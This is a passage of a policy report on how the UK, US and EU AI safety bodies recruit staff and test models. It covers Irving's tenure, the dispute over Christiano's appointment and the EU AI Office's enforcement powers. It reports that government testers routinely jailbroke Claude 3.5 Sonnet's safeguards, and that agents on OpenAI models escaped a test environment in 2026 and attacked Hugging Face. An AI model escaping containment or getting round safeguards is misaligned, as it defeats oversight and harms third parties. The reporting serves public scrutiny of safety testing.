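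This is the best first-hand support for Irving's claim that the institute has strengthened the labs' safeguards. It also raises the same worry he had at DeepMind, because a company can release a model sooner, and to more customers, if government experts have helped repair its safeguards. Irving could reply that the repairs make the public safer if the company was going to release the model anyway. That is often true, but labs' safety teams can make the same argument for their own work.

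Outsiders have trouble judging how much the institute has achieved. TIME reported in 2025 that the institute often did not disclose its test results or say whether companies had acted on them, and that it had yet to prove that its testing made AI systems safer. By May 2026, according to The New York Times, it was publishing research but sharing much of its work only with certain agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is justified because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. But the secrecy also means that readers must largely take Irving's word about his influence. He wrote that much of the activity happened behind the scenes and added, "I assure you it is happening".

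The institute's independence also has limits. Its researchers have no product to ship, but they need companies to keep sending them models. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, and he thought this was hard to avoid under a purely voluntary system. That gives the institute a reason to be tactful when a company ignores its advice. Labenz gathered from Irving that voluntary cooperation was working well but some developers took no part. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, October 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder".

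### Working inside government

In his leaving essay, Irving writes that friction with government "has in many ways reduced". He thinks this is because officials who get results by doing things differently gain more freedom to do so again. The institute's class approval has gradually widened, which fits this pattern.

He gave a slightly different account to 80,000 Hours, saying that the institute was less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined and became a bit more bureaucratic as it grew, although staff kept working to simplify its processes. Both accounts may be right if the rest of government did not obstruct it while the institute added procedures of its own. He was also senior, and an engineer waiting months for a security check might remember more friction.

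Other senior staff have said less about their daily work. Jade Leung took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI, according to *Jade Leung* (Perrigo, 2024). Like Irving, she wanted to influence how society governs AI, and she argued that a public body should make the important decisions because it represents people. The institute, however, can only advise. She spent much of her time hiring staff and overseeing the design of evaluations. In 2026 she told The New York Times that the technology's speed compared with that of governments kept her up at night.

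Yarin Gal's only public testimony is a cheerful quotation on the institute's careers page, which now lists him as a former research director. Chris Summerfield is still a research director and also runs a laboratory at Oxford. Neither had to give up an academic career to join, so Irving's account of what he gained and lost doesn't fully apply to them.

Davies, who was 25 in May 2026, represents a younger group. After studying at Harvard, he chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Some of his colleagues had turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars for what they called a government "tour of duty". Reed, another former employee, worked mostly on pre-deployment testing, but in the podcast he asked about Irving's experience and said little about his own. Peter Wallich, a former risk adviser at the institute, sounds more worried. In GovInsider's *Building resilience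 against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he warned that "the gap between capability and oversight is still widening" and urged governments to build expertise faster. He was criticising the pace of government as a whole and didn't complain about his old job.

None of these people describes officials blocking a paper or ministers ignoring a warning. This is only weak evidence that such things don't happen, because current staff have jobs to protect and former staff may still have duties of confidentiality. The sharpest criticism comes from journalists and concerns the institute's powers and secrecy more than the experience of working there.

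### Irving's advice to other researchers

Irving said he left because his partner was better off in the United States, and he has kept an advisory role at the institute. Several colleagues went with him, which family reasons don't explain. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the institute's alignment team were helping to launch the non-profit, then called Sequent. Two of them, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, were on the founding team.

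Irving still thinks that many safety researchers at frontier labs should move to governments. He told 80,000 Hours that labs already employ a lot of them, so each additional one adds less there than they would elsewhere. He said researchers resist this conclusion because each thinks nobody else would pursue their research agenda. He thought they should see themselves as people with broad knowledge of AI safety, whose colleagues would pick up some of their work if they left. He accepted that it would probably be bad if they all left at once.

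This argument is strongest for generalists like Irving, who spent most of his advising time on other people's subjects. It is weaker for researchers who need to see inside a frontier model, because the institute may not be able to give even senior staff that access.

Irving also said that the institute found talented junior researchers much more easily than senior ones, and that the juniors sometimes needed more experienced advice. In his leaving essay he asked experienced research directors to "come and do my job". The institute has since appointed Pawan Mudigonda, formerly of Google DeepMind, as a research director, but in October 2026 it was still inviting expressions of interest in that role. Irving had promised early-career recruits mentoring from "world-class research leaders". He and Leung have both left their full-time posts, so a new recruit has reason to ask who would now provide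 that mentoring.

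## The US institute's 2024 leadership team and the dispute over Paul Christiano

The US institute relied less than its British counterpart on people from frontier labs. In February and April 2024 Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, named seven leaders. Four already worked for the federal government and two worked at universities. Only Paul Christiano had led research at a frontier lab, and he had since founded a nonprofit. The month before Raimondo announced his appointment, a news outlet reported that NIST staff objected to him.

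### The seven posts

Raimondo filled the two top posts first. Elizabeth Kelly became director, with responsibility for managing the institute and coordinating its work with other parts of government, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. She was a White House economic adviser who had helped shape the domestic parts of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order gave the department many of the tasks the institute had to carry out, so Kelly knew what the White House wanted and whom to ask when it was unclear. She was trained in law and social policy, so she needed colleagues who could judge whether a test was sound.

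Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, ran the institute's main technical programmes, including research, guidance for developers and evaluations. She was already a senior scientist at NIST, where she had led work on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the harms an AI system might cause. She knew the methods of NIST's existing scientists and had persuaded companies to use the framework.

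Christiano joined in April as head of AI safety. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists closely relevant experience. He had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique Geoffrey Irving also worked on. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for theoretical research, and launched a project there to test companies' models. That project, which the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce knew as ARC Evals in 2023, became METR.

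Tabassi's and Christiano's duties overlapped because both covered evaluations. Christiano most likely handled dangerous capabilities and Tabassi everything else, but the department didn't say whether he reported to her. That would have mattered to anyone worried about his influence, because he would have had much less freedom if he needed approval for his methods from Tabassi, a career NIST scientist, than if he answered directly to the director.

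Mara Quintero Campbell became acting chief operating officer and chief of staff. She had helped run a Commerce Department agency with 300 staff, where she worked on large spending programmes, including its Covid response. A new institute needs someone with that experience because its researchers can't start work until somebody has arranged their contracts, computers and budgets. Money was also short. NIST was asking Congress for $65 million to carry out the main parts of Biden's order, according to Axios, while the institute was due to receive up to $10 million.

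The other three posts dealt largely with people outside the institute. Mark Latonero, the head of international engagement, came from the White House office that coordinated AI policy. He had also worked on the risk framework at NIST, so he could explain American methods to foreign officials. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who had written about technology and ethics, became senior adviser and led the institute's contact with civil society groups. These groups may have found it easier to raise concerns with him than with a former OpenAI researcher. Many of them already belonged to the institute's consortium of more than 200 companies, universities, unions and nonprofits, which FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* describes.

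Adam Russell had the vaguest title, chief vision officer. His job was to help shape the institute's strategy and explain it to the public. Russell is an anthropologist who ran an AI division at the University of Southern California, and he had spent more than a decade managing research programmes for American defence and intelligence agencies. Those programmes included work on measuring trust, which is close to the institute's subject. Raimondo probably wanted his experience of starting ambitious research inside government. But setting strategy is normally the director's job, and an institute with so little money might have done better to hire another engineer.

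### How an American agency can hire outside experts

NIST has more freedom over pay than most federal agencies. Most federal office jobs fall into fifteen grades, and new employees usually start at the lowest salary in their grade. NIST groups the grades into five broad bands, so a manager can offer a strong candidate a salary well above the minimum. But the law ties the maximum to the pay of certain presidential appointees, and in 2024 nobody in the top band could earn more than $191,900, including the supplement for living in an expensive city. A few senior scientific posts pay somewhat more. The $191,900 limit is close to the UK institute's top rate of £145,000.

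Like British departments, American agencies normally fill jobs by open competition, though they give preference to military veterans. With direct-hire authority, an agency must still advertise but can appoint any qualified applicant without ranking the others. At the end of 2023, the government's personnel office gave agencies this authority for several types of AI job because Biden's order required agencies to recruit quickly. This authority resembles the UK institute's class approval, but the British exception doesn't require an advert.

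An agency such as NIST can also borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets a university lend a professor to the government for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The professor can stay on the university's payroll while the agency repays some or all of the salary, so she need not take a pay cut. State and local governments and some nonprofits can also lend people, but companies can't, so an engineer at OpenAI would have to resign to join NIST.

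It is only partly clear which routes the seven leaders took into the institute. Reich was on public service leave from Stanford, so he might have been on loan or held an ordinary federal appointment. The department did not say whether Russell was on leave from his university. Christiano was probably a federal employee, since his NIST staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), carries the label the agency gives its own staff. NIST could have appointed him by direct hire, but neither it nor the department said so.

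New federal employees also have less job protection than established ones. They usually serve at least a year on probation, during which an agency can dismiss them with few formalities. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the institute's staff were still on probation in February 2025, as the new Trump administration prepared to cut jobs at NIST. A fast hiring route can therefore fill an institute with experts whom the next government can quickly remove.

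### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024 gives the best public view of the team's work. Kelly had announced on 29 August that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum of understanding, which gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British partner. Such memoranda are normally statements of intent that neither side can enforce in court.

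The UK institute was ahead of the American one at this point, having tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June. The two governments had agreed in April to develop tests together, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the American work would build on the UK test, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Anthropic released the upgraded model on 22 October, less than eight weeks after Kelly's announcement.

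The institutes tested the model in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. According to their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first ran draft tests on a set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that held the model back. They rewrote instructions, repaired the test environments and ran the full set, then reviewed the results and corrected a few more bugs. Experience at a frontier lab helps most with finding such faults.

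For many tasks, the testers ran the model as an agent. They sent it a description of the task, a list of its tools and a record of everything it had done. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed a command, such as one to search a file for a password. The testers' software ran the command in a sealed-off virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent everything back to the model. This continued until the model finished or reached the step limit.

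In the American hacking test, the upgraded model solved 13 of 40 challenges (32.5%) and the best of the older models solved 14 (35%). The institutes reported the uncertainty in such scores as a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If each challenge counts as 1 when solved and 0 otherwise, the standard error for the upgraded model is about 0.47 divided by the square root of 40, or 7.5 percentage points. The 2.5-point gap is therefore almost no evidence of which model is better at hacking.

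Without tools, the model did much worse than human experts on most of the multiple-choice biology research questions. But when the testers gave it software for working with DNA and protein sequences, it beat the experts on questions about those sequences.

Both institutes got past the model's safeguards. The US team used publicly known jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into answering harmful requests), and most of them worked. The UK team added jailbreaks of its own and could "routinely" defeat the safeguards, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Anthropic released the model anyway, and neither institute could have stopped it. The institutes noted that companies may have other defences against misuse.

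The US team took its biology questions, hacking challenges, AI development tasks and jailbreaks from public collections. The UK team had written its own software tests and 32 of its 47 hacking challenges. Public tests suit NIST's traditions because anyone can repeat them, but a model may have seen the answers during training, and a developer can prepare for them. The US team probably relied on public tests because it was newer and smaller. If so, Christiano's experience couldn't yet make up for the UK institute's head start.

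The test is harder to connect to particular leaders, because NIST credited engineers, scientists and subject specialists from both institutes but named none of them. Christiano had been in the job for six months and was responsible for designing tests like these, so he very likely helped with this one. Tabassi probably did too, since evaluations were part of her job. Campbell would have had to find the staff and computing power, and Latonero's duties included work with the British. These are inferences from job descriptions, and on a small team the actual division of work may have been quite different.

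The institutes also did not say whether the testers needed security clearance. The American team could have run its published tests without it, because the questions were public. The UK institute withheld its biology findings, perhaps because they would have helped someone make a weapon. Clearance would matter more for a test built on secret knowledge of weapons, and the United States normally gives it only to its own citizens. An institute doing such work would have fewer candidates, or would need partners elsewhere in government.

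The US institute soon gained such partners. On 20 November, the day after the institute published the results, the government announced that it would lead a new taskforce to test AI models for national security risks. The taskforce's members came from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The institute knew about AI models and could now work with officials who knew about nuclear or biological weapons, so it needed fewer specialists of its own.

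The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release but published them four weeks after it. They warned readers not to take the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe or fit for release. They also admitted that users with more time would probably find better ways to use the model and get round its safeguards. These warnings were honest, but they left readers without a clear answer on whether the model was safe. In December the two institutes published a second joint evaluation, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

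### The network of institutes

Latonero's post is easiest to understand in the context of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The United States was its first chair, and the other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The members agreed to work together on research, good testing practice, common ways of interpreting results, and wider information sharing. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations", which suggests that it wanted to leave political negotiation to others.

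Before the meeting, ten governments had to approve the mission statement and a separate statement on how to assess risks. They also had to choose priorities that suited both the United States, home to most of the leading developers, and Kenya, which mostly uses models built abroad. As head of international engagement, Latonero was officially responsible for helping to build a global scientific network for AI safety, so it is reasonable to connect him with this work. The government's account of the launch, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, doesn't mention him by name.

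In October and November, experts from the network's American, British and Singaporean institutes had already jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school-level mathematics, on general knowledge in fourteen languages, and on whether it invented answers to questions about a given text. They met weekly to coordinate, according to NIST. They knew models already scored close to the maximum on some of these tests, but they wanted to practise working together more than to learn about Llama.

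They found that small differences in method could change the results. For example, if one team told the model to work through each mathematics problem step by step and another asked only for the answer, the first team would probably report a higher score for the same model. If two governments published both scores, a company could quote whichever it preferred. Institutes can't rely on each other's results unless they agree on such details.

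Ministers and donors promised more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud, impersonation and sexual images of children. Of this, $1 million was from the AI Safety Fund, which brings together philanthropists and leading AI developers, so some of the money for this public research came indirectly from companies whose products might cause the harm. The US institute also published guidance on reducing these risks.

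### The objections to Christiano's appointment

In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment, citing "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation" who asked not to be named. VentureBeat did not say whether these sources worked at NIST, how many people had threatened to leave, or what jobs they did. Its headline described a staff revolt, but the sources could have been describing the anger of only a few employees. Their account may still be true, since officials who criticise a cabinet secretary's choice have good reason to hide their names, but nobody outside could question them.

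One complaint was about the hiring process, which a source claimed the department had rushed. The source also claimed that staff had learned of Christiano's appointment only that day. VentureBeat also reported that the choice had come directly from Raimondo, although the job was not a political one. If that was true, staff had a reasonable grievance, because even an excellent candidate can look like a favourite when the secretary personally picks a civil servant.

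Some members of Congress already had doubts about how NIST was setting up the institute. In December 2023, lawmakers from both parties complained that NIST had not announced a competition for planned research grants. They were mainly concerned about a possible grant to the RAND Corporation, a think tank with links to the AI industry. People who had followed that dispute were likely to be suspicious of another decision made in private.

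Another complaint concerned Christiano's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Many of its members give high priority to preventing AI from destroying humanity. Some are also longtermists, who give great weight to people who will live in the distant future. Critics of the movement say its focus on a possible catastrophe draws money and attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. They also point out that Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the movement's best-known supporters.

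According to VentureBeat, staff feared that these links could compromise the institute's objectivity. NIST's reputation depends on careful measurement, and much of its influence comes from companies and foreign governments trusting its figures. A scientist who has spent years on such work might reasonably worry about a new leader who seemed to have already decided which risks mattered most.

Christiano's own forecasts added to this worry. On a podcast in 2023 he had spoken of a "50/50 chance of doom" from AI, a remark that SiliconANGLE (2024) repeated when the department announced his appointment. The forecast was a personal judgement about unprecedented events that nobody can check like a laboratory measurement, and it is fair to ask whether someone who holds it can test a model with an open mind.

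### The replies

Christiano's record is the strongest answer to these objections. Very few people had both led safety research at a frontier lab and organised independent tests of frontier models, and the new post required those skills. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told VentureBeat that Biden's order had specifically asked NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and he called Christiano "extremely qualified" for this. If the president had already chosen the risks, Christiano's views about the distant future were less likely to change the institute's priorities.

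Kaushik also said that NIST was in "uncharted territory" trying to test for hypothetical risks, and that he understood why its scientists were apprehensive. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove away some of the best of them. But he defended the speed of the hiring as necessary to meet the order's deadlines. That is a good answer to the complaint about haste, especially as the government had just made direct hiring easier, but it doesn't address the claim that Raimondo had chosen Christiano herself.

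The department never seems to have answered that claim directly. VentureBeat had asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but had not heard back when it published. In April, Raimondo said she had selected the new leaders because they were "the best in their fields". Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, said she was very pleased to welcome them. Her support matters somewhat because the scientists who were said to be objecting worked for her. But she also reported to Raimondo and was unlikely to criticise the secretary's appointments in a press release.

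The department could have settled much of the argument by publishing some details of how it filled the job. Speed alone would be a weak objection if the department had advertised the job and several experts had interviewed the candidates, but the staff's complaint would be much stronger if it had considered only Christiano, however good he was. Britain's Civil Service Commission publishes some details of such appointments.

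The institute's later work is some evidence on whether catastrophic risks displaced all other work. As critics might have predicted, the joint test of Claude concentrated on dangerous skills and did not look at discrimination. But the UK institute, over which Christiano had no authority, chose the same four areas, and the US institute was also working on fraud and sexual imagery at the time. Christiano seems more likely to have strengthened one part of the programme than to have taken over all of it.

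The same test gives little support to the fear that he would exaggerate the danger. The institutes reported that the new model solved fewer hacking challenges than an older one and fell short of human experts on most biology questions. A team determined to raise the alarm would be unlikely to announce those results. The institutes also published error bars and listed the weaknesses of their methods, as a NIST scientist would expect. However, Christiano's exact role in the test is unknown, and colleagues may have restrained him. One careful report also can't show how he would have handled an ambiguous result.

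Christiano may also have had a conflict of interest that the reported objections did not mention. In 2023 Anthropic made him one of the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had the power to choose some of the company's directors and, within four years, a majority of them. Anthropic described the trustees as "financially disinterested", so he should not have gained from a rise in the company's value. But a trustee has influence over a company and some responsibility for its success. If he had kept the seat, he would have helped choose Anthropic's board while his institute tested Anthropic's models.

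Christiano gave up his seat on Anthropic's trust in April 2024 to take the government job. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* later listed only three trustees, and he was not one of them. Another of the original five, RAND's chief executive Jason Matheny, had left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano's resignation removed the formal conflict, but he still had friends at the company and knowledge of it. The first model that the two institutes jointly tested before release was Anthropic's, six months after he left the trust. The second came from OpenAI, where he had once run a team. Neither institute said whether he stood aside from any part of those tests.

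The department's official biography of Christiano covers his work at OpenAI, his nonprofit and his degrees, but leaves out his seat on Anthropic's trust. His NIST staff page leaves it out too. Anthropic had announced the seat the year before, but the omissions made it harder for readers to judge whether he could fairly test the company's models. Mentioning that he had resigned from the trust would have helped his case.

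Christiano also had prominent supporters outside the department. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, told Axios that he was "precisely the caliber of expert we need". Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that hiring him showed a "sensible, neutral, and balanced" approach to AI risks. In January 2026 Cuéllar became a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as Anthropic (2026) announced. He made his remark almost two years earlier, so the appointment is no reason to doubt his sincerity, but it would have done little to reassure the NIST staff who worried that a small circle of people was choosing its own members.

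## Technical recruitment at the EU AI Office

Researchers who join the European Union's AI Office work for a regulator, whereas technical staff at the British and American institutes test models that developers have agreed to share. The office is part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate their models, and fine providers that break the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It needs many of the same skills as the UK institute, but it pays less than that institute and recruits only EU citizens. It took more than two years to find a lead scientific adviser.

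### What enforcement powers add to an evaluator's job

Suppose a company reports that its new model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, and the office's specialists doubt the test behind that claim. Under Article 91 of the Act, the office can request the test records. It must state its legal basis, set a deadline and warn the company that it can be fined for a misleading answer, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the records don't resolve the doubt, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* explains that the office can then ask for stronger safeguards, or order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of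 €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

When the UK institute's red team gets past a model's safeguards, it tells the developer and relies on the developer to fix the problem. At the EU AI Office, the same finding could become evidence in a legal case. The company's lawyers would look for a faulty tool or an unfair scoring rule, and the company could challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Evaluators therefore have to keep records that will withstand a legal challenge. The Commission's job description for technology specialists includes building benchmarks and running evaluations, which are common tasks at AI safety institutes, but also investigating possible infringements in teams with lawyers, sometimes jointly with national authorities.

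Technical facts can decide whether the Act applies. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before release, and some lawyers think it doesn't cover the incident. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. To make that argument in a case, the office would need people who can reconstruct what the agents did and where the damage occurred.

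With these powers, the office has less need than the UK institute to keep developers friendly. The powers may also make company staff more careful about what they tell the office. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, described the office's approach before August as very cooperative. An engineer who once explained a strange result over the phone may now want a lawyer to approve the answer.

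### How the office hires technology specialists

The office advertises for technology specialists as contract agents, who are fixed-term EU employees, in function group IV, the highest of four. The first contract lasts one year and the Commission can extend it to a total of six, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). In that call, published in July, the Commission expected to fill about 40 posts during 2027, if the budget allowed. It did not say how many would be for technology specialists rather than legal officers, operations specialists or paralegals.

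Many of the skills the AI Office wanted are common at frontier labs, such as training large models, attacking their safeguards and studying their internal workings. It also invited social scientists, auditors and forecasters to apply. Experience of regulation was an advantage but not a requirement.

Applicants to the EU AI Office must be EU citizens with a working knowledge of a second EU language. The citizenship rule excludes an American engineer at a San Francisco lab, whom the UK institute might hire, but not a French colleague. Applicants register in the EU's central recruitment database and send the office a separate form by 8 September. When a suitable post comes up, the office may invite them to a multiple-choice test and an interview, and it can still decide not to hire them. The job is also subject to conflict-of-interest rules.

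The Commission's call did not list a salary. Legal and policy officers could expect about €4,100 to €8,600 a month in late 2024, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024). Technology specialists probably earn similar amounts, because the Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026) puts a lawyer at the office in the same function group as the specialists. The top of that range is about €103,000 a year, well below the UK institute's £145,000, although EU staff pay little tax.

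The office has nevertheless recruited some people with the background it needs. It hired 27 technology specialists through two rounds in 2024, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (September 2025). The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND. Simon Möller joined from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. But at least two of the office's staff left for the UK institute in 2025.

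National governments can also lend staff. In July 2024 the European Commission asked them for six technology specialists, seven legal officers and seven policy specialists, for one year with extensions of up to four. Staff on loan from a national ministry would return there rather than to a frontier lab, but they are also less likely to have frontier lab experience.

### The head of safety and the lead scientific adviser

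When the EU AI Office opened in mid-2024, the Commission had filled all the office's senior posts except head of the AI safety unit and lead scientific adviser, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). Those were the senior posts that most needed scientific knowledge.

Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole office, ran the safety unit for about a year and a half while it had no permanent head. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the job had gone to Delescluse, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal. His knowledge of how the Commission works should help him build cases and win budgets, but he has to rely on his staff to judge whether an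 evaluation is sound.

The AI Office's lead scientific adviser was meant to direct its scientific work on general-purpose models, especially testing and evaluation. The Commission first looked for candidates among existing EU staff. Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that an official with the right credentials would be hard to find, and that specialists would be less willing to join an office without a well-qualified scientific leader. The Commission found no suitable internal candidate and opened the post to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*. Applications closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty a year later.

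As enforcement began, the Commission finally announced that it had chosen Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford. He studies the verification and control of systems whose behaviour is partly random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Verification researchers try to prove that a system will stay within set limits, a more demanding standard than passing a series of tests. That training should make him a good critic of weak evidence. Neither Oxford nor the Commission mentioned any experience at a frontier lab, so he may rely on colleagues such as Möller to know how companies build and test their models.

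### The scientific panel

The office can also consult a panel of 60 outside experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The experts warn the office about systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models). They also advise it on how to evaluate models and which ones the strictest rules should cover. The Act lets the office appoint panel members to carry out evaluations on its behalf, which could partly make up for a shortage of staff.

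Panel members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and most of them work at universities. The European Commission selected them for their expertise but allowed no more than three nationals of any country. It preferred candidates of the underrepresented gender when qualifications were equal. Members do not have to be EU citizens, so the panel includes people the office could not hire as contract agents. Two of them, the American Miles Brundage and the Briton Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI.

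The Act requires panel members to be independent of AI providers. Each member has also signed declarations of confidentiality and commitment, and the Commission publishes members' declarations of interest alongside their biographies. This makes their ties easier to check than Paul Christiano's were in the US in 2024. But publishing a declaration does not by itself exclude a member from a discussion, and some interests are less obvious than shares in a lab. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded the evaluator Apollo Research. The Act requires providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, so strict enforcement could bring more work to organisations like his.

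Abate's position is also unclear. In early November 2026 the Commission still listed him as a member of the panel, three months after announcing that he would advise the office itself. The list may have been out of date. If he held both roles, he would be helping to give the office independent advice while working for it.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about AI systems that had escaped their developers' control and AI that helps build its successors. Punto Informatico reported that the office had followed the panel's advice in questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. But the panel's experts have other jobs, so they cannot replace staff who follow one company's models from month to month.

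### Staff numbers and complaints about hiring

The office had 145 staff at the end of July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety unit and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Other reports that week put the safety unit at 36 or 37. In May 2024 the Commission had planned for a total of 140 staff (Euronews, 2024), so the office reached its original target at about the time its full powers began.

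These figures do not separate technical staff from lawyers and policy officers. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). If most of the 38 people in the unit in July were technical, it had at least 20 technical staff. The compliance unit may have some too, since the July call covers technology specialists for both units. The UK institute, which does not enforce any law, has more than 100 technical staff.

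Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units together needed at least 200 people. They had 72 in July 2026. Even if all 40 of the planned contract agents joined these two units and nobody left, they would have 112, little more than half his minimum. Voss gave his figure before the office had handled any cases, so it is a rough guide at best. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, also thought the office had too few people to supervise every provider closely. She counted about 35 working on enforcement and urged the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

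Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. This matters for recruitment because specialists in hacking may not be the right people to investigate manipulation or threats to fundamental rights.

Critics blame the shortage on pay, delays and the citizenship rule. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the Parliament, told Transformer that the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI experts can earn. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, said that candidates had taken other jobs during a hiring process that lasted months. The article disclosed that his institute helps fund Transformer's publisher. Siddhi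 Pal of the think tank Interface said that Europe has few such experts, and that many of them move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

The Commission has responded mostly by discussing staff numbers. Virkkunen described the safety unit's technical staff to the Parliament and said that the EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the office. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the 2027 budget, although Fortune (2026) reported the expansion as already under way. More posts would not remove the obstacles that McNamara and Uuk described. The July call kept the citizenship rule and the central test, and included a warning that the Commission might postpone or stop recruitment.

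### The first information requests

The office used its new powers within a month. It sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported Virkkunen's confirmation of the requests before then. In one set, the office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

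These requests show that the office can act quickly, but they provide little evidence of its technical capacity. Anyone can check whether a company has published a summary, but writing good questions about evaluations takes more skill, and noticing what is missing from the answers takes even more. On 9 November, eleven weeks after the requests, Virkkunen said that the companies had replied and the office was still analysing their replies. She described requests for information as the first step and said that investigations might follow. She did not mention any evaluation by the office itself, which would be a much better test of its specialists.

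On 6 November the office had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the office lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. More staff would only partly solve this problem if, as she thought, the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

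Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the office also depends on companies' own definitions. A company decides what counts as safe, which result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and it doesn't have to disclose that these were choices. She proposes a public list of such choices so that the office can see how each provider made them. Former lab researchers could help because they know where in a project people make these decisions. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the labs, which would require the office to find even more specialists willing to work on its terms.

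## Collin Burns's appointment and removal at the US centre

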